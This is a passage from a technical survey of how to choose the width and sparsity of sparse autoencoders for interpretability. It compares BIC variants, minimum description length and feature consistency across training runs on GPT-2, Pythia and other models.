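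The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, which the analyst doesn't know. Watanabe's widely applicable BIC (WBIC) avoids calculating it. The analyst raises the likelihood to the power 1/log n, samples parameters from the resulting posterior, and averages their negative log likelihood. This average has the same leading terms as the negative log marginal likelihood. For the GPT-2 example, the analyst would have to sample from a posterior over about 25 million parameters, with the likelihood raised to the power 0.05. Watanabe also assumes independent data and a technical condition that generally fails when a model is both singular and wrong, as an SAE probably is.

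Drton and Plummer's singular BIC needs no sampling. It starts with the smallest model, where it equals BIC. For each larger model, it takes a weighted average of the penalties that would apply if that model, or each of the smaller ones, were true. The weights depend on the models' scores, and solving one quadratic equation per model makes the scores and weights consistent. The resulting penalty never exceeds BIC's. But the method needs the learning coefficients, and Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, notes that mathematicians know only a few of them.

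The closest theoretical result concerns non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes a data matrix as the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries. In *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference*, Hayashi, Maeda and Esaki (2026) prove that for an M × N matrix, each surplus component adds at most min(M, N)/2 to their bound on the learning coefficient, although it has M + N entries. An SAE also multiplies non-negative codes by a dictionary, but its codes are mostly zero and its dictionary has negative entries, while their proof requires a true factorisation with strictly positive entries.

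For neural networks, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapts WBIC to measure complexity around one trained solution instead of over all possible parameters. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) supports the accuracy of such estimates for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. This is encouraging for large models, but TopK is a harder case because it switches latents on and off abruptly. No one seems to have made such an estimate for an SAE.

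### When no finite dictionary is true

BIC's consistency assumes that one of the candidates is true. If none is, each increase in width may keep improving the fit by a small amount per token. The total gain then grows in proportion to n, while the charge grows only with log n. With the scaling law as a guide, the width that BIC selects rises steeply with the amount of data:

| Training tokens | BIC charge per latent | Lowest firing rate kept, at 6 nats per firing | Selected width |
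|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 13,600 nats | 1 in 22,000 | 130,000 |
| 500 million | 15,400 nats | 1 in 195,000 | 970,000 |
| 5 billion | 17,200 nats | 1 in 1.7 million | 6.8 million |

Mixture models are the best-studied example of this problem. A mixture assigns each observation to one of several groups, much like an SAE with k = 1, and users often want to know how many groups there are. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) proved that some popular Bayesian mixtures, which allow infinitely many groups, do not converge to the true number even when they assume the right form for the groups.

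Placing a prior on a finite number of groups solves that problem. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) used this approach to find three groups among 72 leukaemia patients, which matched the three known types with few exceptions. It also warns that if the groups do not have exactly the assumed shape, the estimated number can be expected to grow without limit as the data increase.

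Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved under mild conditions that when the component model is misspecified, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components goes to zero as the data grow. In their simulations, contaminating 1 percent of the data from two normal groups made the number grow. On gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, the method found the accepted number of groups with 100 cells and then exceeded it as they added more. If the analyst sets a maximum, the estimate typically reaches it. BIC could fail in the same way on a sweep of SAE widths by selecting the widest dictionary.

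The analogy is not exact, because some growth in the dictionary may be legitimate. More text contains more rare features, and a wider dictionary can represent them. *Using Akaike's information theoretic criterion in mixed-effects modeling of pharmacokinetic data* argues similarly that drug concentrations in the body come from systems too complex for any model to be correct, so a suitable model should grow with the data, and AIC's focus on prediction seems preferable. This is a good defence if the aim is prediction. If the aim is recovery, latents for new features are desirable, but latents that only patch the model's errors, for example by tiling a feature manifold, are not. Neither AIC nor BIC distinguishes between the two kinds.

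Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, offer a remedy. They assume that the observed data are only close to data from the model, and show that this roughly amounts to raising the likelihood to the power

$$\frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}$$

Coarsening changes little when the number of observations, n, is small. When n is large, the method behaves as if there were only α observations, so the fit can no longer outweigh the complexity penalty. On data from two skewed groups, the standard method for fitting normal mixtures added components as n rose to 10,000, while the coarsened method, with α = 100, stayed at two.

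The analyst has to choose α, and Miller and Dunson give no way to learn it from the data. In the GPT-2 example, setting α to 1 million tokens would keep a latent that gains 6 nats per firing only if it fired at least once per 565 tokens. Choosing α is therefore much like choosing a minimum firing rate by hand.

There may also be no reasonable α for an SAE. The method allows an average misfit of 1/α nats per observation. In the example with three colours and three shapes, independent on/off priors use 3.82 nats to encode a choice that needs only ln 9 = 2.20, so the misfit is 1.6 nats per input. Allowing for this requires an α below one, which leaves less than one observation's worth of evidence for learning the dictionary. Coarsening suits models that are nearly right, and the assumption that codes are independent may be too inaccurate for it.

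A single α also treats every part of the model as equally wrong. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) tested this with two skewed groups. Coarsening worked when both were equally skewed, but split the more skewed group into too many components when the skew differed. *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) instead sets a tolerance for each component, and proves that this finds the right number of components in large datasets under certain conditions. An SAE might need something similar, since a latent for a fixed phrase probably fits its tokens much better than a group of latents spread along a curve fits theirs.

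## Description length as a rule for width and sparsity

AIC and BIC penalize the dictionary's parameters but not the codes, although an SAE produces a new code for every token. Description length includes both, because it is the total number of bits needed to send someone the activations using the SAE to compress them. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best width and sparsity are those that minimize this total.

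### Code length and probability

In a two-part code, the sender transmits a model and then the data encoded using that model. For an SAE, the model is the dictionary, sent once, and the encoded data are the codes for every token. If the receiver must recover the activations exactly, the sender also transmits the residual, x − x̂.

In the best possible code, an outcome of probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three. For N tokens, the length per token is therefore

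$$L = -\log_2 P(x \mid z, D) - \log_2 P(z) - \frac{1}{N}\log_2 P(D)$$

The description length is the number of bits needed for the residual, the code and a share of the dictionary. Apart from the change of units (a nat is 1.44 bits), it is the negative log of the joint probability of activations, codes and dictionary. Maximising the joint density over the codes and their scale sent every code to zero and λ to infinity. This collapse doesn't happen with a real message because the sender has to round each value to a finite precision. A rounded value has a probability of at most one, so it never takes fewer than zero bits, and setting all the codes to zero increases the bits needed for the residual.

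A two-part code is longer than the marginal likelihood requires because it specifies one set of latent activations for each token. In the earlier example with duplicated latents, the sender would have to specify which copy of each active latent is on, which takes 64 extra bits per token. This is an advantage for interpretability because it penalizes duplicate latents, which are unwanted.

### Dictionaries for images

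In *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2010) outlined how to use description length to choose both the size and the sparsity of a learned dictionary. They described the method in full in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011). Their data were patches of photographs, mostly 8 × 8 pixels.

For each patch, the sender uses log₂ m bits to state how many columns are active, then the logarithm of the number of possible sets with that many columns to state which ones. Each active column also needs one bit for its sign and some bits for its size. The code for the sizes averages over many exponential distributions, so the analyst does not have to know the scale of the sizes.

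The residual has two components, Gaussian measurement noise of known variance and a heavier-tailed part for whatever the dictionary fails to describe. This is more realistic than treating the whole residual as noise. The sender predicts each pixel of a dictionary column from its neighbours and transmits only the prediction error, so smooth columns take fewer bits. With n patches, each entry has a precision of 1/√n, which adds ½ log₂ n bits per entry, as in BIC.

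To code a patch, the algorithm starts with no active columns and repeatedly makes the change that shortens the message most. It stops when no change shortens the message further, so the number of active columns varies from patch to patch. Ramírez and Sapiro choose the width in one of two ways. The forward method starts with an empty dictionary, adds a column along the main direction of the remaining error, retrains, and repeats until the message stops getting shorter. The backward method starts with a large dictionary and removes the least-used columns as long as this shortens the message.

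On a general collection of photographs, the backward method reduced 256 columns to 250 and used 4.1 bits per pixel, compared with 8 in the original images. They then compared the methods on a single photograph of boats:

| Method | Columns selected | Bits per pixel | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 seconds |
| Forward | 34 | 5.19 | 800 seconds |
| Forward, with less retraining | 20 | 5.22 | 150 seconds |

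The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many columns as the smallest, but its message is less than 2 percent shorter. Any of the three would do for compression, but such a small difference is a bad sign for estimating how many features there are, because the selected width depends mostly on where the search starts.

The dictionaries worked well in applications. When Ramírez and Sapiro used them to remove noise from four standard photographs, the results were close to those of a leading method that needed careful tuning. They call their method parameter-free, although they fixed the precision of the coefficients at a value that had worked in their experiments.

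They also let the probability that a column is active depend on whether it was active in neighbouring patches, which improved the denoising slightly. The same method might suit language models, where neighbouring tokens depend strongly on each other. A latent that was active on the previous token would then take fewer bits to identify.

### SAE codes as messages

Ayonrinde and colleagues brought description length to SAEs in 2024. They leave out the residual and instead set a tolerance, the largest error they are willing to accept. Among the SAEs within that tolerance, they choose the one whose codes take the fewest bits. If each active value takes B bits, the length per token is at most about

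$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

where log₂ m is the number of bits needed to name one latent out of m. A sparser code names fewer latents, but it usually needs a wider dictionary to reach the same error, and each name then takes more bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula with a public SAE for GPT-2 small that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. With 7-bit values, its codes take 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. They give 13,993 bits for this case.

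That last figure should be 2,006 bits, because naming one sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 = 1,999 bits and the value of the latent takes 7 more. When a reader of an earlier online version asked about the number, the authors explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, and pointed out that 1,999 is still more than 1,405. The later paper still gives 13,993. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest message of the three, but the one-latent dictionary's message is only 1.4 times as long as the SAE's, instead of ten times.

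The comparison with dense activations is also much closer than it looks. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE explains only 93 percent of the variance, but they count the dense version as lossless. If the dense version may also lose 7 percent of the variance, the theoretical minimum for unrelated, equally variable entries is ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits per entry, or 1,473 bits in total. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so they should need fewer. A dense code could therefore match or beat the SAE's 1,405 bits, although practical codes need somewhat more than the theoretical minimum.

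The bound for the SAE is loose too. In the running GPT-2 example, with 64 of 16,384 latents active, naming each latent separately takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. But a list of 64 names also conveys their order, which the receiver does not need and which accounts for 296 of those bits. An entropy code, which gives shorter messages to more probable outcomes, avoids this waste. If each latent is on independently with probability 1/256, it needs

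$$16{,}384 \times H(1/256) \approx 604 \text{ bits}$$

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a latent that is on with probability p. With 7-bit values, the whole code takes about 1,050 bits instead of 1,344. Real latents fire at very different rates, which would lower the total further.

### Choosing among SAEs with the same error

To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues measure the entropy of each latent instead of using the bound. They train several SAEs whose error is within the tolerance, then round each SAE's codes as coarsely as the tolerance allows. They compute each latent's entropy from a histogram of its rounded values and add up the entropies for each SAE.

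They tested this on the handwritten-digit SAEs described earlier, which all had a mean squared error of about 0.015. Five bits per nonzero value were enough, since rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001. With many active latents, most of the message consisted of their values, and its length grew in proportion to L0. With very few active latents, the dictionary had to be so wide that specifying which latents were active took many bits. The message was shortest between these extremes, for the dictionaries of pen strokes.

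This is the best evidence that description length can find a useful dictionary. Reconstruction error was the same for all these SAEs, and minimising L0 would have chosen the dictionary of near copies of whole digits. The minimum description length also lay close to the width at which the number of dead latents began to rise, although Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test this systematically. But handwritten digits are simple, and it is easy to agree that strokes are the right parts, whereas there is no such agreement about the parts of a language model's activations.

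### When splitting a feature pays

Description length also gives a threshold for feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10 percent of tokens. A dictionary with one latent for each takes 2H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per token to say which are on. A split dictionary has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. If both features are present with probability q, it takes

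$$2H(0.1 - q) + H(q)$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. The split one always has the lower L0 because it never uses two latents at once, so minimising L0 would always favour splitting. Under description length, the better choice depends on q. If A and B are independent, q is 0.01 and the split dictionary takes 0.954 bits, which is worse than not splitting. Splitting is better once q exceeds about 0.025, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.16. At q = 0.05, the split dictionary takes 0.859 bits.

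Sparsity and description length also favor different codes for hierarchical features. Suppose 20 percent of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. An ordinary SAE can use one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which takes 0.938 bits per token and has an L0 of 0.2. The sender can instead first say whether the token concerns an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. This takes H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.5) = 0.922 bits per token, with an L0 of 0.3. The second code is shorter even though more latents are active on average. It also keeps a general animal latent that fires on birds, whereas a sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption, in which that latent stops firing on birds. To use this code, the SAE's encoder and decoder would need information about which latent is the parent of which.

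These thresholds depend on the code as well as the data. The two dictionaries for A and B distinguish the same four cases, so a code that used the dependence between latents would need the same number of bits for either. The threshold appears only because Ayonrinde and colleagues sum the entropies of the latents separately. Summing them this way also gives the wrong answer for the three colours and three shapes, where it favours the nine composites, as independent on/off priors did.

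### Short codes that nobody can read

Ayonrinde and colleagues have a reason for treating latents separately. A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress activations further, but a reader could then understand a latent only by knowing which others were active. With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs to consider, before counting larger groups. They therefore require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of a code is roughly the sum of the explanations of its latents:

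$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

An ordinary SAE meets this condition because its decoder adds up columns. A decoder with a hierarchy also meets it if the reader treats each tree of latents as one unit. *PolySAE* (2026), which uses k = 64 and 16,384 latents on GPT-2 small as in the running example, does not meet it because its polynomial decoder adds interactions between latents. Its codes would therefore not be comparable under this rule, though they might be shorter for the same error.

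Independent additivity does not guarantee that each latent represents one thing. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this in a simple model where features are perpendicular and either on or off. They measure message length by L0 and do not count the length of the dictionary. In one example, three features, i, j and l, share two latents, both of which may be active. One latent represents l. The other can represent either j alone or i and j together, and the mixture gives the lower error whenever j occurs with i more often than without it. A short and accurate code can therefore require mixed latents, however well the SAE is trained.

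Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixing depends on how often features occur together, not on their correlation. This seems to contradict the earlier example, where the best amount of B in A's column was zero if A and B were independent. The results probably differ because the paper's model has no constant offset. Without an offset, the best amount is P(B | A), which is positive even for independent features.

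They also question whether existing scores can detect the mixing. Allowing more active latents and a larger error should make purer latents possible, so a good score should improve as these limits loosen. Among TopK SAEs for Gemma, the automated interpretability score worsened in 89 percent of comparisons. This is weak evidence against the score, because their theorem concerns the best possible SAE within each limit, and a trained SAE with looser limits may be worse than one with tighter limits.

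### What the tolerance and the dictionary decide

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary because all the tokens share it. In the GPT-2 example, 12.6 million decoder weights at 16 bits each add only 0.4 bits per token. But the rule is meant to choose the width, and including the dictionary's bits can greatly affect that choice.

The table uses Gao and colleagues' scaling law to find the k at which other widths would reach the error it predicts for 16,384 latents and k = 64. The code lengths come from the bound with 7-bit values. The dictionary takes 16 bits per weight, and its total length is divided among 500 million tokens.

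| Width | k needed | Bits for the code | Bits for the dictionary | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 64 | 1,344 | 0.4 | 1,344 |
| 65,536 | 23.7 | 545 | 1.6 | 546 |
| 262,144 | 12.7 | 318 | 6.4 | 324 |
| 1,048,576 | 8.3 | 223 | 26 | 249 |
| 4,194,304 | 6.0 | 174 | 103 | 277 |

If the message excludes the dictionary, it keeps getting shorter as width increases over the whole range. If it includes the dictionary, it is shortest at between one and two million latents, close to the width that BIC selects. With 50 million tokens, the best width falls to roughly 300,000 latents, so this rule also selects wider dictionaries as the data grow. Only the direction of these results is informative, because the law's coefficients describe GPT-4 and the law may not hold for such small k. The tendency toward small k is worrying because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that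 an L0 far below 200 gives mixed latents, at least on Gemma.

Sending the residual would make the tolerance unnecessary, but the resulting rule would penalize active latents even more. By the same law, doubling k from 64 to 128 would save about 47 bits per token on the residual, while identifying the additional latents would take about 475 bits, not counting their values. Treating the remaining error as noise therefore takes fewer bits. But the language model may still use some of that error, so an analyst trying to understand the model would not want to discard it.

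With a fixed error tolerance, the ranking of two SAEs can depend on the value chosen, since one might have the shorter code at a large tolerance and the other at a small one. A reader raised this possibility with Ayonrinde and colleagues, who expected it to happen if all values had the same precision but had not tested it rigorously. Another suggestion was to choose the precision separately for each latent, since some may only need to be on or off. Ayonrinde and colleagues used the same precision for every latent, but an on/off latent already takes one bit or less when code length is measured by entropy.

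Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, choose the tolerance by experiment. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely until simple predictors trained on them became less accurate. Accuracy at identifying and outlining objects hardly fell until the rounding error reached about 20 percent of the variance, but depth estimation kept 95 percent of its accuracy only up to an error of about 10 percent. This method is more meaningful than picking a tolerance arbitrarily, although it gives different tolerances for the same activations depending on the task.

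They used the result to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose latents activate together in blocks. A block can represent a feature that varies in several directions, such as the orientation of a curve. Specifying which latents are active also takes fewer bits with blocks. Choosing 16 of 4,096 four-latent blocks takes about 148 bits, while choosing 64 of 16,384 separate latents takes 600.

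Fel and colleagues trained 288 configurations and counted the bits for the names, values, residual and dictionary. Reconstruction improved with every increase in width, sparsity limit or block size. But with a tolerance of 20 percent, the design with perpendicular columns in each block had the shortest description when blocks had two to four dimensions. In a less constrained design, the best size was one to three dimensions, where a block size of one gives an ordinary SAE. They warn that the minima are shallow and trust only the general direction. Description length is therefore more reliable for ruling out some poor choices than for finding the best one.

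A penalty can also stand in for the bit count during training. Zhao and colleagues interpret their penalty on each latent's largest code as the bits needed to add that latent to the dictionary, and their L1 penalty as the bits needed for the codes. Their later work describes the first penalty as selecting latents and the second as compressing the data with those latents. The correspondence is loose, because a latent whose codes are all tiny adds almost nothing to the first penalty, but its decoder column takes as many bits to send as any other.

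No published study seems to have used description length to choose both the width and the L0 of a language-model SAE. Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 figures are for one existing SAE and two hypothetical extremes, not a sweep. Their procedure requires training many SAEs to the same error, which they acknowledge may take a lot of compute, and they suggest adding the entropy of the codes to the training loss instead.

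## How far features reappear when training is repeated

The criteria so far all score a dictionary from a single training run. An SAE starts from random weights, so a second run with the same data and settings gives a different dictionary. This is harmless if only the order of the latents changes, but if the latents themselves change, the score applies to just one of several possible dictionaries, and the analyst needs to know how much the others differ.

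### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so researchers match latents by direction, usually with the cosine similarity between decoder columns. It is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent the most similar latent in the other dictionary. One-to-one matching instead uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing π with the highest average similarity:

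$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \cos\big(w_i, w'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here $w_i$ and $w'_j$ are decoder columns from the two runs.

Suppose one run has perpendicular latents for cats and dogs, while the other has a single latent halfway between them. Both animal latents have a cosine of 0.71 with the mixed one. Nearest-neighbour matching therefore finds a counterpart for both, but one-to-one matching can pair the mixed latent with only one of them. This difference seldom matters in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods matched almost the same latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

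Most studies count a latent as shared if its match has a cosine of at least 0.7. This threshold is lenient because it allows an angle of 46 degrees, so about half of the column's squared length can lie in other directions. It is still far above chance for a model like GPT-2 small. With 16,384 random columns in 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbour has a cosine of only about 0.14. Chance similarity is higher in smaller spaces. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported a similarity of 0.73 in a 128-dimensional network. This was 2.44 times the random value, which was therefore about 0.30.

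Requiring the encoder to match too can make a much larger difference. Under a strict rule from Paulo and Belrose, two latents count as a match only if the encoder and decoder matchings both pair them, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied several rules to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48 percent of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with a latent from another run, but only 1.7 percent met the strict rule. Adding a penalty on the weights raised the strict figure to 12.5 percent but lowered the decoder-only figure to 43 percent, so whether the penalty appears to help depends on the rule used.

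Averages can also hide variation between latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the average absolute cosine similarity over one-to-one pairs of latents. A score of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a fairly similar partner, or that most have a nearly identical partner and the rest have no similar partner.

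Cosines are also misleading when all the columns share a component. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped the activations of Pythia-160M into clusters. The average cosine between the cluster centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. Without that subtraction, columns that stay close to such centres look alike between runs even if they represent different things.

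### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Under the strict rule, 42 percent of latents had a counterpart in a second run. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

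With nine runs, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had a 42 percent chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight. Some latents therefore reappear reliably, while others hardly ever do.

Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared a smaller fraction of their latents when the dictionary was wider or k was larger, and a larger fraction when training was longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more of their latents between runs than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies had found that runs on GPT-2 shared more than 90 percent of their latents, but those studies used narrower ReLU SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed, which sets the starting weights. These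 SAEs may therefore look more consistent with one another than independent runs would.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations, each on a billion tokens, with the same width and sparsity as the running example (16,384 latents and k = 64). For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent whose decoder cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

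The rates had two peaks. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5 percent. The table compares designs at the same width:

| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
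| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. The results agree with Paulo and Belrose's on the effects of k and of the L1 penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but the table suggests that the number of active latents is part of it. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and has far fewer unstable latents. Similarly, the JumpReLU SAE with 93 explains as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80.

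Song and colleagues ranked the designs differently. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations, and TopK had the highest average similarity, about 0.80, well ahead of ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Dead latents may explain part of this conflict, as Paulo and Belrose suggested in a discussion that Brzozowski and Chung cite. A latent that never fires is barely trained, so its column would resemble one from another run only by chance. Song and colleagues found many rarely active, inconsistent latents in their ReLU SAEs, which lowered the average. They also chose each design's settings to maximise consistency. The ranking seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the activation function.

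### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction than stable ones. In the GPT-2 runs, they fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of each kind, removing four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than offset the difference in firing rates. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions. Removing the stable ones worsened both much more.

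The typical unstable latent also fired on words that begin with certain letters, while stable latents more often represented phrases, grammatical roles or topics. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, and 39 percent of the explanations for unstable latents mentioned a substring, compared with 11 percent for stable ones. GPT-5 identified the stable latents from the explanations alone with 88 percent accuracy, although the test had only 100 examples.

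Latents that fire rarely are generally less consistent across training runs. Song and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.51 between matched latents that fire at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent group. But frequency does not fully explain the differences in consistency, since Paulo and Belrose found many latents that had no counterparts but fired more often than latents present in all nine runs.

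Unshared latents can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's examples fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity with 86.5 percent accuracy, but its match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A researcher who trains a single SAE could easily miss such a latent.

When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's trained weights with random ones as a control, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still had convincing explanations. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one here, whereas average interpretability scores failed to separate trained from random networks in Heap and colleagues' experiments. But a stable latent can still be the wrong unit. In the example with three colours and three shapes, every successful run with nine latents and k = 1 should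 find the same nine colour-shape composites.

### Why the runs disagree

Under ideal conditions, there is only one dictionary to find. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding, which applies if every code has at most k nonzero entries, different codes always give different activations, and the dictionary reconstructs a sufficiently rich set of examples exactly. The dictionary is then unique, apart from the order and scaling of its columns. The theorem guarantees a rich enough set of size

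$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

which is about 10³⁶³ examples for the GPT-2 settings. A much smaller set may be enough, but real SAEs also leave a good deal of the variance unexplained, so the theorem does not guarantee a unique answer for them. It fits a small test in which 16 features shared eight dimensions. The latents of a TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty.

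Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss having many local optima, and suggest that the abrupt switching in TopK may make the problem worse. The experimental design supports this explanation because it rules out differences in the data. The remaining possibilities are that training stopped too early or that the starting weights led the runs to different solutions.

Much of the disagreement between short runs comes from stopping training early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 in a small arithmetic network, while similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes cases where reconstruction seemed to have converged but the similarity of decoder columns between runs was within 1.5 percent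 of the level expected by chance.

Longer training reduces the disagreement but does not remove all of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell to about 10 percent after a billion tokens and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows how different solutions could arise even with unlimited data. Once an SAE has learned a latent, the remaining error changes, and so does the direction that would reduce it most. The latents learned early can therefore determine which ones the SAE learns later.

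**Rare features.** A shortage of examples does not seem enough to explain why rare latents are less consistent. In the 500-million-token runs, latents that fired 54 to 1,200 times per million tokens had at least 27,000 examples each. If they stood out from the noise as clearly as in the earlier GPT-2 calculation, their estimated directions would have a cosine above 0.99 with the true ones, but the average cosine between matched latents in this group was only 0.84. The noise in the data was also the same in both runs, so it could not by itself make the runs differ, although scarce data might make more solutions nearly equally good.

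Limited width more plausibly explains why rare features fail to reappear. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on synthetic data with 800 features, divided into ten groups that occurred at different rates. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34, so common groups received more than their share. Most rare features had no latent of their own, and the random initialization could influence which ones did.

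Too much width also reduces agreement between runs. With 80 equally common features and 160 latents, each true feature had a close match in the dictionary, with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average cosine between runs was only 0.77. The surplus latents had no features of their own to represent and varied from run to run. With 80 latents for 800 equally common features, both averages were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. A language-model SAE could have both problems, with too many latents for common topics and too few for rare ones.

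Two runs might also represent the same part of the activation space with different latents. Suppose some features fill a 20-dimensional subspace evenly in all directions. One run could use 40 latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each of 20 perpendicular axes, and another could use the same arrangement rotated at random. Both would reconstruct the activations equally well with the same number of active latents. But the cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run would typically be about 0.5, so few latents would count as shared. More data would not make the runs agree, because every rotation has the same loss.

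Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing the subspaces that unstable latents span in different runs. They found the main directions among one run's unstable columns and measured how much of another run's unstable columns those directions could account for. The directions accounted for almost as much as the other run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable columns in one run also worked about equally well on the others. So the individual latents differed between runs but came from similar regions of the space.

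These regions are so large that two unrelated ones would overlap a good deal by chance, which weakens the evidence. The unstable columns had an effective rank of 59 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. Part of this difference may come from the smaller number of unstable latents, about 1,600 compared with 8,600 stable ones, since fewer columns tend to fill a space less evenly.

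They also tested the idea on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The 80 unrelated features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions, while the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. This shows that features in a shared subspace can be hard to identify individually even when the others are easy to identify.

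However, rotation within the plane doesn't seem to explain a rate that low. If each run had placed 20 latents in random directions in the plane, almost every latent would have had a neighbour within 46 degrees and would have counted as shared. Even four evenly spaced latents per run would have been enough for all of them to count as shared. The SAEs probably used very few latents for the plane, or learned latents that combined directions inside the plane with directions outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable latent in a real model comes from a shared subspace.

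**Encoder error.** The decoder learns from the codes the encoder produces, so encoder mistakes can distort the dictionary. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that an SAE with a correct dictionary can still have incorrect codes. To separate encoder errors from dictionary errors, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the encoder with a conventional sparse-coding algorithm that uses the same learned dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares ConSDL, a sparse-coding method, with SAEs, partly on consistency between runs. Training methods that change the relationship between the encoder and decoder provide more evidence on this explanation.

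### Aligning the encoder and decoder

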